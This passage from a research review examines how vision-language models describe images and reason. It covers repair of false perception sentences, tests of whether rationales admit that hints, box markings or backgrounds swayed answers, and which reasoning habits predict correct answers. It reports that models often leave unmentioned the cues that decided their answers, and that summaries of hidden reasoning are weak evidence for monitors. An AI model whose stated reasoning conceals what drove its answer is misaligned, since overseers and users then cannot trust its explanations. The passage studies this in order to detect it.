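Uppaal and colleagues also tried to repair false descriptions while the model was reasoning. A second judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first false sentence that matters to the question. The model learns that this sentence misdescribes the image and gets up to three attempts to rewrite it, then continues from the corrected version. The table shows the effect in percent:

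| Model | Benchmark | False perception sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

False descriptions became much rarer in every case. Accuracy usually rose too, but OpenVLThinker lost three points after shedding four-fifths of its false sentences.

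The judge's objection can give away the answer, much as CARE's repair message could, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that truer descriptions lead to better answers. If the model has just written that a woman isn't wearing a hat, learning that this is false tells it that she is. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude as the detector on MMVP, ThinkLite-VL's rate of false sentences still fell to 2.1%, but its accuracy dropped from 35% to 32%. The gain may therefore come partly from what Claude sees in the image.

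One Claude model selected the sentences and another graded them. The two agreed almost perfectly on which steps were false, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 98 out of 100, so they may share mistakes that a person would catch. But the rate also fell with the replacement detector, which came from another company, so shared mistakes can't explain most of the improvement.

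Uppaal and colleagues' counts show that the models fixed 2,096 of 5,532 flagged steps (38%) at the first attempt and 3,315 (60%) within three, although they write that over 90% of the false steps were corrected within three attempts. The models were much worse at finding the errors themselves. When ThinkLite-VL acted as its own detector, its rate of false sentences fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%, and its accuracy dropped slightly.

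### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Every sentence of a rationale can be true while the thing that decided the answer goes unmentioned. To look for such omissions, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added irrelevant cues to 100 questions from CV-Bench about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera:

| Kind of cue | In the text | In the image |
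|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The options in a different order | The objects with left and right exchanged |

Each question came in two versions, one with the cue favouring the right answer and one with the cue favouring a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures how much the cue matters. If, out of 100 questions, a model gets 20 right only with the helpful cue and 8 right only with the misleading one, the gap is 12 percentage points. Balasubramanian and colleagues kept only the cues whose gap was unlikely to be due to chance. For the questions where the answer had followed the cue, they had GPT-4.1 sort the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned it but dismissed it, or never mentioned it.

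Many models had large gaps even when nothing in the prompt had taught them to follow the cue. Models trained with RL had smaller gaps and acknowledged the cues far more often than the others, which practically never did, however large their gaps. Even the RL-trained models mentioned cues in the image less often than cues in the text, and they almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object. Showing a model 25 worked examples that all followed the cue didn't make it more likely to mention the cue.

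The division into training types is not exact, because Balasubramanian and colleagues class VLM-R1 with the models trained on copied solutions, although its developers used RL. The test may also count some rationales as omitting the cue when the cue did not affect the answer. In the example above, the answers to eight questions moved against the cue, which shows how much answers vary for other reasons. Roughly eight of the 20 that moved with the cue may also have done so by chance, and in those cases a rationale that leaves out the cue is accurate.

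Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. A user's hint is a respectable reason for an answer, and a thick box isn't. They looked for the same pattern in cues that occur naturally. Waterbirds is a set of pictures in which the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background may or may not suit the bird. The table gives results for six of their twelve models in percent:

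| Model | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, misleading background | Reasoning relies on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 | 36 | 94 |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97 | 49 | 41 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 | 62 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 64 | 76 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 85 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 |

All the models often acknowledged the background, and RL made no obvious difference. LLaVA-CoT, which learned from copied solutions, acknowledged it most.

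In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models had to say whether a person was blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in the set. Eleven of the twelve models were 2 to 10 points less accurate on blond men and dark-haired women than on everyone else. Many models mentioned the person's gender, but none acknowledged relying on it in more than 1% of cases.

This fits the suggestion about reasonable-sounding cues, but the comparison between the two sets is weak. A gap of a few points means gender probably changed few answers, so most of the rationales that don't cite it may be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the opposite mismatch on Waterbirds, where its written reasoning relied on the background 70% of the time, although a misleading background lowered its score by only 7 points. Stated reliance on a cue is therefore only a rough guide to how much the cue mattered, and can overstate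 or understate its effect.

A contradiction in the reasoning sometimes reveals a cue's influence. In one response, the model writes that a refrigerator looks smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is "indeed closer". Such reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. A monitor could look for them even when the model doesn't mention the cue, but they were rarer with cues in the image, which models also mention least.

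### Summaries in place of reasoning

Outsiders can't read the reasoning of some closed models. OpenAI gave Balasubramanian and colleagues what it calls a "detailed summary" of o4-mini's reasoning. The Gemini models' reasoning was also hidden, so the researchers prompted those models to write out their reasoning as part of the answer.

Summaries of a model's reasoning and reasoning written into its answer both differ from the text the model produced while it was working. A summary can drop a passing remark about a hint or a mistake the model later corrected, so an omission from a summary is weaker evidence than an omission from an open model's full reasoning. In a companion test on text-only questions, o4-mini and Gemini acknowledged cues somewhat less often than open reasoning models did, and Balasubramanian and colleagues think this may be partly because their reasoning could be seen only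 indirectly. A model may write the reasoning in its answer after it has already decided, and the same applies to the forms that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 filled in for Bourigault. Errors in these texts matter because users read them, but the texts can't show how the model arrived at its answer.

### Which habits go with right answers

Close reading can also test the suspicion that training teaches models to look thoughtful. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 rationales from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Seven of the models were VLMs, which supplied 7,000 of the rationales. The labels cover nine habits, such as planning, correcting an earlier step or expressing doubt. For each habit $b$, they computed its lift:

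$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

An invented case with 100 rationales shows how to calculate it, and also how it can mislead:

| | Correct with doubt | Correct without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 8 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Hard questions | 12 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| All questions | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Over all questions, the model is right 40% of the time when it expresses doubt and 70% of the time when it doesn't, so doubt has a lift of −30 points. Yet accuracy is the same with or without doubt on easy questions (80%) and on hard ones (30%). The lift is negative only because the model expresses doubt mostly on hard questions.

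Nyandwi and colleagues therefore also had models answer the same question eight times and compared the attempts that showed each habit with those that didn't. The table shows six of the nine habits in VLMs. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of MathVista rationales with the habit. The third gives the lift, in points, across three visual benchmarks. The last gives the difference, in points, within the same question for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL thinking model on MathVista.

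| Habit | Thinking models | Instruct models | Lift | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 55.2 | 4.3 | +20.1 | +15.3 |
| Expressing doubt | 51.6 | 7.2 | −16.1 | −1.7 |
| Considering alternatives | 21.6 | 3.7 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Confidence that suits the reasoning | 58.8 | 42.3 | +72.2 | +18.6 |
| Recognising missing information | 57.3 | 30.6 | +62.0 | +13.6 |
| Using the appropriate knowledge | 74.6 | 49.2 | +53.7 | +16.6 |

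Nyandwi and colleagues count the first three habits as amplified by reasoning training, but the last three have the highest lift. They call this mismatch the Amplification-Lift Gap and conclude that training makes models look more deliberate without favouring the habits associated with right answers.

The table supports a weaker conclusion for VLMs. A habit counts as amplified if it is at least three times as common in thinking models. Appropriate use of knowledge can't triple on MathVista because it already appears in 49.2% of the instruct models' rationales. It counts as largely unchanged even though it rose by 25 points, more than consideration of alternatives did. On VisualPuzzles, a benchmark of visual logic puzzles, the high-lift habits did stay about the same or become slightly rarer.

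Comparing attempts at the same question narrows the gap further. Attempts that express doubt are then almost as accurate as those that don't, as in the invented case. Self-correction, the most amplified habit on MathVista, ranks third of the nine, close behind the top two, so corrections are more than decorative, at least in this model.

The very high lift of well-judged confidence is also partly due to the grading. VLM rationales with this label had correct answers 98.8% of the time, but GPT-4o was shown the correct answer along with the reasoning, and a judge with that information is likely to label a confident argument for a wrong answer overconfident. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the well-judged label is rare on lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is poor, but the same judge decided which answers were lucky guesses.

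Rationales that made accurate claims about the image were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the rest, a difference of 60.9 points. Those that merely mentioned what the image shows were right 3.3 points less often than those that didn't. Thinking models neglected the image less often than instruct models (36.0% of rationales against 47.4%), but they more often described things that weren't there (24.7% against 18.0%). The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against other judges and by hand only on text-only reasoning, so nobody has established how reliable these visual labels are.

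Self-correction seems to matter less in larger models. On MathVista, its lift fell from 30 points in Qwen3-VL's 2-billion-parameter version to 5.9 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of its rationales, compared with 11.3% for its instruct counterpart, but was only 1.7 points more accurate. Either many of these corrections do little, or the instruct model corrects itself without writing it down. The labels can't distinguish these possibilities because they cover only the visible text. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, more than half of the recoveries from a planted falsehood happened without any mention of it, so a label for self-correction would miss them.

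The habits can also appear before reward training. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3-7B, a text-only model, after SFT and before RL. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of its rationales, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary instructions. Copying examples was therefore enough to produce the habit, though its lift of 16 points suggests that the model wasn't only repeating phrases.

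Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge that lift can't show whether a habit causes right answers or just accompanies them. To begin testing causation, they prompted Qwen3-4B-Thinking, another text-only model. A prompt that encouraged the three high-lift habits raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 84.8% to 90.6%, and a prompt to express doubt at every step lowered it to 80.2%. But the first prompt only slightly increased well-judged confidence, from 58.6% to 62.0% of rationales, while it cut expressions of doubt from 55.0% to 33.8%. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from less hesitation. Nobody has yet run the same test on a VLM.
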